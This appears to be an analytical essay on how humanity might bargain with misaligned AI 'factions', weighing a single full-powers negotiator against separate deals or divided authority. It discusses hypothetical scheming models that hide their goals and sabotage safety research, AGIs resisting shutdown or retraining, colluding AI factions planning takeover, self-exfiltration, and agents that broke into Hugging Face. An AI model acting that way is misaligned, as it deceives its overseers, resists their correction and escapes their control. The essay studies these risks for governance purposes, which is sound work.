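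The economist Bryan Caplan feared that a modern despotism would not collapse. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he observed that twentieth-century totalitarian governments fell after losing wars to outsiders, or changed after their own leaders lost faith in the system. Richer and freer countries helped cause that loss of faith, because people could compare their own country with them. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no better-run country for its subjects to compare it with.

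Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes a similar point about exit. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he said that a world state would be unchecked because "there would be no outside left". He expected very high taxes if people had nowhere to move, and compared the result to an East Germany that nobody could leave. He also rejected the idea that a world government could leave most decisions to local authorities, arguing that if its main task were to prevent a nuclear war or a climate disaster, it would have to keep too much of the power for itself.

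All three were discussing governments that rule over everything. A negotiator could leave taxes, schools and criminal law to existing states, and people could still compare countries and move between them. They would lose that choice only in dealings with AI, where no government would have a policy different from the negotiator's. The wider argument applies if enforcement spreads until the negotiator supervises ordinary political and economic life.

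Modern technology also weakens Kant's reason for expecting collapse, because a ruler who can monitor distant provinces as closely as the capital may not lose control as the territory grows. That should worry anyone who shares Caplan's fear, especially since a negotiator that polices side deals would have to build such a monitoring system.

### Fear as a route to power

A full-powers negotiator could exist only if many governments surrendered powers they normally guard. Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe describe what could persuade them to do so.

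*Voyages to the End of the World*, published in 2025 by the American religious journal *First Things*, traces the Antichrist, the final tyrant of Christian prophecy, through four works of fiction. In the Hoover interview, Thiel says that novelists writing around 1900 imagined a charming man who came to rule the world but could not explain why anybody let him. After 1945, he argues, nuclear weapons gave people a reason to be frightened enough to accept a world state, so a would-be ruler could gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety.

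The essay's historical evidence comes from the early nuclear age. A 1946 propaganda film presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a choice between life and death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that lasting peace required world government. Its fictional example is the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the Americans and Soviets then form a world government to defend the planet.

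*Watchmen* is closer to the AI case than the film is. The jurist Carl Schmitt, whom Thiel and Wolfe cite, doubted that humanity could unite politically "because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet". AI factions could become that enemy. The negotiator's officers would then have a reason to keep the public frightened, since their powers would be hard to justify once the danger had passed. Their exclusive right to deal with the factions would help them, because nobody outside the institution could ask Faction A whether it had made the threat the officers reported.

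The history also contains evidence against the theory. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years without forming a world state, and Thiel and Wolfe themselves write that the Cold War put the project aside. People feared nuclear war, but not enough to overcome their fear of each other. AI factions might unite people even less than nuclear weapons did, because Factions A and B would each recruit human allies.

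Thiel grants that a danger can be real even if fear of it is useful to a tyrant. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both catastrophe and a world state, but more about the world state, because hardly anyone does. That is a reason to give a neglected danger more attention, but it doesn't show that the danger is larger. He also argued that preventing anyone from developing dangerous AI would require monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". This overstates what is needed if AI development depends on large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors can count. But finding every secret conversation between a person and an AI faction might require monitoring on that scale.

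Thiel leaves room for agreements between countries, but suggests that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they will read the details and hold out for better terms. For talks with AI, a government could likewise choose delegates who doubt that any deal is worth having.

Many critics find Peter Thiel's theory of the Antichrist suspiciously convenient for him. In the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir benefits from light oversight of surveillance technology, and AI companies in his network benefit from permissive rules. Lichtenberg allows that the theology may be sincere but thinks it closes the debate, because nobody can discuss AI regulation in good faith with people they regard as servants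 of the Antichrist.

Thiel used the harshest language in lectures he gave in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he called the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" for favouring a world government that would stop science. Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), is much milder. It mostly concerns Pope Benedict XVI's views on the end of the world and his quarrel with the theologian Hans Küng, and mentions AI only in a list of things that frighten the young.

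Thiel's financial interests are a good reason to check his claims about particular regulations, but they can't show whether a frightened public would accept a world state. Readers can assess that argument without trusting him, and Caplan reached a similar conclusion about world government by another route. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could itself serve the Antichrist. This objection is more awkward for Thiel's position than for the argument, because a negotiator enforcing exclusivity would need similar tools whether or not Palantir supplied them.

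### The American refusal

Official American policy also reflects a fear of centralised control. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, which the White House published, Kratsios (2026) repeated his 2025 rejection of global governance and explained further why he had warned of tyranny. He argued that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and centralisation. He wanted each country to govern AI according to its own needs.

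Kratsios repeated the refusal at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a good future depends on sovereign nations, responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear", and that no global regulator could secure it. His argument clearly resembles Thiel's, although he was discussing regulation and did not mention bargaining with AI.

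The policy leaves room for some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the White House as highly sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working with allies against particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). This position is compatible with a common rule against helping AI systems that have escaped their developers, but much harder to reconcile with an institution that could punish American companies.

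Fear of tyranny is only one of the US government's motives. After meeting Xi in September, Trump gave a more practical reason for avoiding deeper cooperation with China: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). He has also warned that international governance could hold the US back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the American position to a policy of spreading US technology and standards abroad, and to doubts that AI poses large-scale risks.

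These other motives might disappear once Factions A and B appeared. A government could hardly keep doubting that misaligned AI was dangerous while one faction controlled a neighbour's power grid. An American lead over China would also matter less if the leading systems no longer obeyed Americans. The worry about tyranny would remain and might grow, because governments would have more reason to accept emergency powers.

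Not every government shares that worry. The Irish Times reports that at the same Security Council meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework based on consensus. Singapore's foreign minister later suggested a UN convention on AI safeguards. But a negotiator without American consent could not stop others from bargaining over much of what the factions would want, because the United States is home to many of the leading AI companies and the largest operators of data centres. Axios (2025) had already warned that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

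A full-powers negotiator would therefore have to overpower the United States, persuade it to join, or be the United States. Reason reports that Thiel, in his lectures, described America as both the most likely base for a world state and the centre of resistance to one. Trump justified keeping foreigners out of American AI by saying that America is ahead. After an attack by Faction A, a president could cite the same lead to argue that America should bargain for everyone.

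## The view that many separate deals, or none, would be better

A single negotiator would be unnecessary if companies, charities and governments could each strike useful deals with AI systems on their own, or if bargaining with such systems were always a mistake. People who hold these two views disagree mostly about how capable the AI is. Those who favour separate deals usually have in mind an AI too weak to take over, while those who reject bargaining have in mind one that could soon do so.

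### What a company could offer its own model

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes deals between an AI company and a model it has built. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals while it waits for a chance to act on them. The proposal doesn't involve AI factions or anyone bargaining for humanity.

It starts with a story set in March 2028, when a company's model, CoCo-Q, has automated software engineering. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its work and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over. CoCo-Q may gain nothing from this, because CoCo-R probably has different goals.

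Under the proposed deal, the company would give money to a foundation set up to further CoCo-Q's interests. In return, CoCo-Q would stop its sabotage, demonstrate that it is misaligned, report security holes and reveal any signals it uses to collude with other copies. It could direct some of the money to any harmless purpose once the company had checked part of its work. The rest would stay invested until people had better tools for telling whether it had kept its word.

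A made-up example shows why both sides might accept a deal. Suppose CoCo-Q has a 0.5% chance of ending up with everything if it plots against people, and people have a 50% chance of staying in control, or 60% with CoCo-Q's help. People offer CoCo-Q 2% of all future resources, which it would get only if they stay in control. By helping, CoCo-Q can expect 1.2% of those resources, more than twice what it could expect from plotting. People can expect to keep 58.8%, up from 50%.

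Redwood Research has in mind deals with AI systems that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, because a stronger system would demand much more. How much an AI demands also depends on what it wants. One that cares about its own comfort, or about a cause such as animal welfare, may value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so a company might satisfy it with relatively few.

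### Why an AI might doubt the offer

CoCo-Q would have good reason not to believe the company, because the company controls almost everything CoCo-Q reads. In the comments on Nardo (2025), *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Mikhail Samin points out that a model can't easily tell a real contract from a fake one. Nardo agrees, and suggests that a model with unrestricted access to the internet and video calls would be harder to fool than one whose inputs are all filtered. David Manheim replies that this access also makes the model harder to monitor.

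The model also has to admit to being misaligned before it receives any compensation, and the company could then retrain it and give it nothing. By default, the model doesn't remember the talks after they end, but the company keeps the transcript. Redwood Research suggests that companies promise compensation for the admission itself. It also suggests a norm against lying in any message that carries a special marker only the company can produce.

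Today's law offers little help, because an AI is not a legal person and can't sue. The foundation is meant to get around this. Its trustees would have a duty to represent the AI, so the AI would mainly have to trust them instead of the company. Nardo also discusses an arrangement in which the company signs a contract with named individuals, who promise the AI to use the money as it wishes. This relies more on personal honesty and less on how courts would treat a new kind of case. Nardo has come to think that particular people's record of keeping promises would provide most of the credibility, whatever the legal or cryptographic device. The commenter eggsyntax proposes that an escrow agent hold the money, so that the named individuals aren't tempted to keep it. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, doubts that an AI would expect fair treatment from courts that humans created and staff.

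The more an AI doubts that it will get what it was promised, the more people have to offer it. If CoCo-Q thought it had only a one-in-three chance of getting its share even if people stayed in control, the offer of 2% would be worth 0.4% to it, and it would do better to keep plotting. An offer of 5% would be worth 1% and would still leave people better off than no deal. But Redwood Research points out that an AI may also find a very generous offer harder to believe.

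### Contract rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, whose work on war between humans and AI came up earlier, would let AI systems make enforceable deals with anyone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should allow AGIs to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and their goals often differ from the public's.

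Salib and Goldstein think humans and AGIs would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that owns a partly misaligned AGI has a reason to switch it off or reprogram it, since an AGI that shares 80% of the company's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. The AGI can predict this, so it has a reason to resist. Each side does best by trying to disable the other, although both would prefer peace to a damaging fight.

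A peace treaty between people and an AGI wouldn't solve the problem, because if either side broke it, the other might not survive to enforce it. Threatening the AGI with punishment would achieve little if it already expected to be shut down. Giving it a right not to be shut down would also be unreliable, since the right would cause people to lose about as much as the AGI gained, and they could take it away later. Trade is different because both sides gain from every exchange. People might sell an AGI computing power, for example, and buy a cancer cure from it. After many such exchanges, each side would have more to lose by destroying the other.

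Suppose that peace is worth 30 to each side and a war in which both attack is worth 10. A surprise attack is worth 40 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If trade contracts raise the value of peace to 50, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. A side that expects peace now has no reason to attack, but a side that expects an attack should still strike, because 10 is better than nothing.

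Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AGI could design ten drugs or inspect two bridges in an hour. It could design five drugs in the time it takes to inspect one bridge, so it gains by paying a slower human inspector and spending its own time on drugs. The argument shows that trade can be better for the AGI than leaving people alone, but not that it is better than taking their land and electricity to run more copies of the AGI.

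Salib and Goldstein see these rights as a basis for placing legal duties on AGIs, and a court could at least take property away from an AGI that owned some. They don't claim that the rights would remove the danger.

Under this view, there would be billions of contracts, which is almost the opposite of giving one negotiator the exclusive right to make deals. A negotiator with full powers would have to forbid this trade or license it. A common rule could limit parts of it, such as how much computing power anyone may sell to an AGI, and leave the rest to buyers and sellers.

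### Whether a few people could offer enough

A company can put money in a trust, but it doesn't own the 2% of all future resources in the CoCo-Q example. Several AI researchers and forecasters argued about this problem in July 2025, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. In that post, Daniel Kokotajlo reposted an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AI takes over, and he argued that better defences could make a takeover much harder.

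Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson, who had argued with Rose Hadshar against a single Western AGI project, asked why they would not make a deal with some human group instead. Finnveden favoured offering deals, but he thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

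Davidson replied that "just a few people" would have to agree to pay, and that an AI with diminishing returns would not need a large share. He conceded that a large fraction of the stars would be much harder to offer credibly. Finnveden agreed that some AI systems might be happy with a big bitcoin wallet. But he thought a few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that other people wouldn't reverse, or weapons to defend its share. He thought some government would probably have to be involved for an AI to have lasting bargaining power that didn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

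By the end, they disagreed more about how much the AI would want than about whether a few people could make a deal. Suppose any of twenty governments can cancel a payment, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The payment then has about a 36% chance of surviving, so the AI would want nearly three times what it would accept if payment were certain. If only one government could cancel the payment, its chance of surviving would be 95%.

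A negotiator that could bind all twenty governments would reduce this discount. But its promises would be only as reliable as the negotiator, and an AI might worry about what the negotiator's successors would do.

### Who bears the cost of a separate deal

A deal's effect on outsiders depends largely on what the AI receives and when it can use it. If CoCo-Q accepts money for revealing its sabotage, everyone else becomes safer too. But if Faction A buys a data centre from one government, it may use the centre against people elsewhere.

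Redwood Research would withhold most of the payment from the AI until the world was stable. Raemon, commenting on Nardo's proposal, wants no payment until people can reliably stop rogue AI systems, and considers a promise to pay in 2029 too risky. Delaying payment protects outsiders, but Faction A would have little use for a delayed payment if it expected to be deleted this year.

Stephen Fowler objects even to carefully designed deals. He thinks they would give AI systems more ways to manipulate society, and he worries that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. Another commenter, Knight Lee, replies that many of those researchers would do so anyway, and that a few defectors probably wouldn't decide whether AI takes over. That is plausible when a researcher has only a modest sum to offer a weak model, but less so when a government can offer an AI faction a data centre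 and protection from deletion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention a case from eighteenth-century Bengal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The British East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become its ruler. Soon the company was ruling Bengal in practice. The agreement was between one man and a foreign company, but everyone else in Bengal had to live with the consequences.

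Governments could forbid the most dangerous deals without giving anyone a monopoly on talks. They could, for example, let companies offer their models money held in trust but ban payments in weapons, server access or legal protection. Such a ban would need less policing than a rule that only one body may negotiate.

### The case against any deal

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no human institution, however united, should rely on promises from a future superintelligence. They consider a young AI, which people could still shut down, that offers to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humanity if people let it become a superintelligence. An AI company might be very tempted to accept, especially if a reckless competitor were two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone, including the first AI.

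Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to make a deal, partly because they doubt that the AI would have anything like human honour. People benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, but a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a mind that keeps promises only when its reputation is at stake. As a result, people sometimes keep promises even when it no longer benefits them. The methods that produce AI are very different and probably wouldn't give it the same dislike of cheating.

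A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its side of a deal, because nobody could punish it for breaking the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its position with that of European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. They acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their treaties, and that some rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters. The history therefore shows that a weak party takes a large risk in such a deal, but not that the stronger party always betrays it.

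Even an AI that could bind itself would have trouble proving it. Suppose a buyer values a working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing. Paying $8,000 makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But dealers who realise the buyer can't tell the difference will offer their broken cars, which makes it harder for honest dealers to sell good ones. People are in the same position with an AI. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to know whether the tools worked. The AI might also be sincere and wrong about what it will want later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this, cautiously, with an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four.

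This argument is much stronger against some deals than others. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep their promises. In their example, people also go first, by letting the AI grow, and then have to hope that it keeps its side of the deal. Redwood Research reverses the order, so CoCo-Q has to help before it receives most of its compensation, and it never gets permission to become a superintelligence.

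A negotiator dealing with Faction A could take similar precautions, such as leasing it servers for a month at a time and demanding something useful before each renewal. This works as long as people can still refuse to renew the lease and survive the consequences. It fails if one month's computing power is enough for Faction A to become unstoppable.

A single negotiator would be no better than twenty governments at predicting what an AI will want once it becomes a superintelligence. If the negotiator misjudged Faction A, the mistake would bind everyone, whereas a government acting alone might leave others free to refuse the deal. Separate deals lose that advantage if a single bad one is enough for Faction A to take over.

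### Whether rival AI systems would side with each other

A negotiator can play AI factions against each other only if they remain rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could make reliable deals with each other that people could not join. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, studied programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. MIRI proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages.

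Two superintelligences might understand each other's reasoning well enough to do something similar. They could also build a third AI that both trusted, and hand over power to it in small steps. People can't inspect an AI's reasoning this well, so they couldn't secure a promise in the same way. But Yudkowsky and Soares use proof only as a stand-in for other kinds of reasoning, and a result about short programs may not apply to Factions A and B. If the factions run on large neural networks, each may find the other's reasoning almost as hard to inspect as people do.

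The factions might reach an agreement without reading each other's minds. Suppose human delegates meet Faction A once a month and propose a joint attack on Faction B. If the two factions exchange thousands of messages between meetings, Faction B may learn of the plan and make Faction A a better offer before the delegates return. People would lose out because they negotiated too slowly, even if the factions disliked each other more than they disliked people.

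In the LessWrong comments, a user called GideonF suggested why one AI might side with humans against other AIs. If three AI systems took over together, each might get a third of everything. One of them could instead use humans' resources to defeat the other two in return for, say, 80%. An AI certain that its partners would share fairly would side with humans only if it thought their deal had at least a 42% chance of working. If it gave its partners only even odds of sharing, a 21% chance would be enough.

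Thane Ruthenis replied that any such deal would be fake. He argued that people could not verify or enforce it, that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful, and that it would rig any tools it gave them for checking its promises. Both he and GideonF could be right, because an AI might sincerely prefer to fight its rivals with human help and then keep the other 20% as well.

Davidson doubted that AI systems could trust each other more than they trusted people. Members of a group that plans to break the law and deceive humans have good reason to doubt one another's promises, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. People can also offer deals openly and back them with courts, so one faction could betray all the others by reporting them.

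Finnveden answered that the AI systems could avoid relying on promises by making sure each kept some power after the takeover. He also thought that people would eventually be unable to judge which factions were misaligned, so an informer could falsely accuse its rivals. Davidson hoped that some evidence would be easier to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its company's computers.

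There is little direct evidence on either side. European empires shared an interest in conquest but fought each other repeatedly, often with indigenous allies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together, but they ran on one company's models, so their cooperation is weak evidence that systems with conflicting goals would do the same.

If Factions A and B formed an alliance, a single negotiator could no longer make them bid against each other, but it could still keep human groups from undercutting one another.

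### A ban would need enforcers too

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, so that nobody has to rely on its promises. A ban needs no negotiator, but someone has to enforce it by counting advanced chips, inspecting data centres and stopping any government that refuses to comply. A full-powers negotiator would need many of the same powers to prevent side deals.

Officials enforcing a ban would have no authority to sign deals for humanity, so a faction would gain less by capturing them than by capturing a negotiator. A faction might still pay an inspector to overlook one data centre. The officials could also use their powers against political opponents, as a negotiator's officers could. A ban would be easiest to enforce before any AI faction existed, when inspectors could concentrate on the largest developers. Stopping new projects would not remove Factions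 A and B once they were running on stolen or rented servers.

In his essay, Buterin is wary of relying on a hegemon, a single dominant power that watches everyone for threats. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it works, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone enough body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the most powerful AI systems have to be safe.

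Kokotajlo therefore wants international regulation of AGI. He says this would create a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one, not in the dangerous sense. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, replied that any of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that he did not expect a binding treaty without major reform. The veto makes it hard for the council to become a tyranny, but it would also let the United States or China block action against its own AI companies. A body that could overrule both countries would be much closer to the hegemon Buterin fears.

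## The view that one voice can be combined with divided authority

Humanity might not need a body strong enough to overrule both the United States and China if several bodies shared the work. That work includes deciding what humanity may offer, talking to the AI factions, approving the result, handing over the chips or electricity, and stopping people from cheating. A negotiator with full powers would do most of this itself. Under the middle view, the negotiator would only talk to the factions, and people it doesn't control would do the other jobs.

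### Who would do what

Suppose Faction A wants server space to run 1,500 copies of itself. An assembly of governments has already written a mandate that lets the delegation offer server space by the month but forbids it to discuss weapons. The delegation negotiates the terms. A ratifying body, whose members the delegation can't appoint or dismiss, then reads the transcripts and votes. If it approves, the countries and companies that own the data centres switch on the servers. If a government later makes a side deal, the other governments decide whether to cut off its supply of chips.

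A faction that captured this delegation would gain a persuasive advocate, but the advocate couldn't give it any servers. The delegation's officers would also struggle to rule anyone, because they would have no inspectors or soldiers.

Forethought describes a drastic way to let the weaker parties to a deal enforce it, and credits the idea to the AI Futures Project. In its example, smaller allies supply the United States with advanced chips in exchange for access to its best AI. The allies worry that a US government with superintelligence would no longer need them and would cut them off, so they demand switches that could destroy American data centres if that happened. Governments hosting Faction A could likewise each keep a way to shut down the faction's servers that no official of the negotiator could disable.

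If that power were split up, Faction A would worry more about governments shutting it down for no good reason. A deal that any one of twenty governments could end would probably not survive, just like the payment that any of them could cancel. With the same 5% chance that each government would want to end it, the deal would have about a 36% chance of surviving. That would rise to about 92% if at least three governments had to agree to end it. It would therefore be better for humans to require wide consent before a deal than to let each government cancel it afterwards. But waiting for three governments to agree would also slow the response if Faction A broke its word.

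### How limits can strengthen a negotiator

A negotiator who needs approval can sometimes win better terms than one who can accept any offer. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. If the seller knows this, the buyer will struggle to convince him that $16,000 is a final offer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a slightly higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent whose board has authorised $16,000, and won't meet again for months, is in the same position.

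Putnam (1988) built on this idea by describing international negotiation as a game at two tables. Leaders bargain with foreigners at one table, and at the other with people at home whose approval they need. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that the people at home would approve. A large win-set makes a deal more likely, because the two sides' win-sets have to overlap. But a negotiator with a small win-set can say he would like to accept an offer but could never get it approved. During talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

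Putnam concluded that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship bargain at a disadvantage, because they can't credibly claim that public opinion prevents them from conceding. If he is right, a negotiator with full powers might get worse terms than one whose agreements must be ratified, as well as being more dangerous.

Suppose Faction A would concede up to 60 of 100 units of resources, and humans get nothing if the talks fail. A negotiator who needs no one's approval and splits the gain equally gets 30 for humans. If a ratifying body refuses anything under 45, Faction A would still prefer a deal at 45 to no deal. If the body insists on 70, the talks fail.

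A floor of 45 would add nothing if Factions A and B were already bidding against each other up to their limits, since humans would then get 60 anyway. A floor helps most when humans face a single faction or an alliance of several.

Humans would also have to set the floor without knowing Faction A's limit. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. A free negotiator who splits the gain gets 30 on average. A floor of 40 secures 40 every time. A floor of 60 produces no deal half the time, so the average is again 30. With a floor of 70, the average drops to 17.5. The best floor in this example is the largest amount Faction A is certain to accept. If failed talks could lead to war, humans would have even more reason to be cautious.

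### Why an AI might not believe the floor

A floor works only if Faction A believes the ratifying body would reject a lower offer. But when the vote comes, the body has to choose between the deal and no deal. Putnam quotes an American congresswoman who was worried about the 1986 tax bill but supported it because the alternative was "the death of tax reform". An assembly offered 40 units would face a similar choice if the alternative was nothing, and Faction A could reasonably expect it to accept. To be believed, the assembly needs a reason to refuse, such as a law it can't change in time or voters who would remove anyone who accepted less than the floor.

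The voting rule can also strengthen the negotiator's position. In a hypothetical assembly of 100 delegates, 55 would accept a deal worth 30 units or more, 20 would hold out for 45, 15 for 55, and the last 10 for 70. Under a simple majority, a deal worth 30 passes, so requiring a vote gains nothing over letting the negotiator settle freely. A three-quarters rule requires 45, and a nine-tenths rule requires 55. Unanimity requires 70, which Faction A won't concede.

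Ratification also makes humanity's promises less certain. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator makes a promise honestly and then can't get it ratified. The other side will demand better terms if it fears this, and may exaggerate its fears to get them.

Faction A could try to bind itself too. If it committed to concede no more than 20 while humans committed to accept no less than 45, the two sides couldn't reach a deal. Schelling pointed out that a commitment has to be visible to work. Humans can make theirs visible by publishing a law, which might give them an advantage over an AI that can't prove it has bound itself.

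An opponent can also try to undo a commitment. In the house example, the seller could pay the other party to the bet to release the buyer, and a faction might try to buy votes in the ratifying body. It could also argue that its offer already meets the conditions. A persuasive AI might convince delegates that 35 units of computing power are worth 45 units of land. Schelling thought commitments usually needed to rest on a principle, because it is hard to explain why one number is acceptable and a slightly lower one isn't. Delegates could more easily defend a ban on AI control of weapons than a demand for exactly 45 units.

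Limiting the subjects under discussion can protect a negotiator from threats. In Schelling's example, a delegation with authority only over tariffs on cheese and cars has no power to respond if the other side threatens to raise some other tariff. Similarly, a delegation authorised to discuss only server space couldn't offer Faction A anything in exchange for sparing a power grid. The faction might attack the grid anyway, so governments would need someone else to handle the threat.

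### Evidence from European negotiations

Research on the European Union gives the theory mixed support. *Bargaining power in the European Union* tested how well different formal models predicted 66 legislative decisions. The most accurate model included how much each participant cared about the disputed issue. Domestic constraints were not a particularly important source of bargaining power.

Koenig and Slapin (2004) found more support in the negotiations over the Treaty of Amsterdam, which revised the EU's founding treaties in 1997. Member states tended to do best if they had a hawkish parliament and were moderately divided at home, while highly divided governments did poorly. Hug and Koenig (2002) observed that governments' approach to the same negotiations suggested they were worried about ratification. They warned that empirical research still lagged behind the theory.

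The results may differ because every member state had to ratify the treaty, so a national parliament could threaten to block it, while its objections to an ordinary EU law may carry less weight. In both cases, the governments expected to keep working together for years, and none was likely to attack the others for refusing an offer. An AI faction might attack if the assembly refused its offer. The gain from 30 to 45 in the example is possible in theory, but the European evidence is a poor guide to how large the gain would be against an AI.

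### Design features from an AGI project

The most detailed relevant design proposals are for a project to build AGI rather than for a negotiator. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI quickly goes on to build superintelligence. The project could then gain such an advantage that it became a world government in practice. Forethought asks how people should organise the project if they take that possibility seriously. It holds its recommendations weakly and doesn't claim that they would be best all things considered.

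Forethought prefers a project led by governments to a private one, because nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought also prefers several governments to one, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Delegates from several governments who negotiated together could also challenge each other's accounts of what Faction A had offered. Private companies would lose their say under this arrangement, even though they might own most of the data centres.

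The coalition would include only democratic countries. Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power to join a global democracy, and fears that pressing for one might lead the country to act alone. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about a tenfold increase. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

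This would leave out most people alive, including everyone in China. Forethought points out that even a global democracy would not represent future people, animals or digital minds. That may be a fair reply to someone who wants to maximise the diversity of views in government, but it is less satisfying to a person outside the coalition whose land the members might offer to an AI.

The recommendation also suits a negotiator poorly in practice. An AGI project can succeed without most of the world, but a negotiator loses leverage whenever Faction B can take its offer to a large country outside the coalition.

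Forethought would give each member a fixed share of the votes, weighted partly by population. With one vote per country, people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States. If every person had a vote instead, a country could gain power by growing its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and one with 5% of the coalition's people could reach a majority by growing twentyfold. The risk would be greater if Faction A could obtain citizenship for its copies. Fixed shares would prevent such a takeover, but Forethought admits that they could become very disproportionate over time. Even if a country's population grew for ordinary reasons, each person there would have less representation.

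The project's first constitution would also be temporary. Forethought expects people to design a better government with more thought and help from advanced AI, so members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Its precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under an interim agreement. An expiry date could help members take back powers they had granted in a panic, provided they enforced it. Much would depend on what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. If the old powers continue, one satisfied member can preserve them by rejecting every change. If the powers lapse, someone still has to honour the negotiator's existing deals, or AI factions will have little reason to trust its longer promises. Countries outside the original coalition might also have no vote on the new constitution.

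Finally, Forethought wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, countries that feared domination might steal the models, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. An outside government that received a share of Faction A's medicines would have less reason to seek its own deal. But it would depend on the coalition's generosity, because Forethought would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

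### Several bargaining bodies in place of one

Authority can also be divided among several negotiators, each representing a different group. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose this for people who produce information, including journalists, researchers and artists. Because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and those with the most capital capture much of its value. Under their proposal, trusted organisations would negotiate with AI companies, not AI systems, over how the companies may use large pools of information and what they must pay for it.

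These organisations could grow out of existing professions, unions and online communities. Competition law is a serious obstacle because regulators might treat the organisations as illegal cartels, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for explicit protection. They acknowledge that collective action by workers could also create an unhealthy "labor cartel".

A similar arrangement for dealing with Faction A might have one body for data-centre space, another for advanced chips and a third for legal protection. Each would prevent its own members from undercutting one another. Sellers of different inputs would bargain separately, which fits Horn and Wolinsky's finding that unions of complementary workers do better when they bargain separately. A faction that captured the data-centre body would still have to buy chips from someone else.

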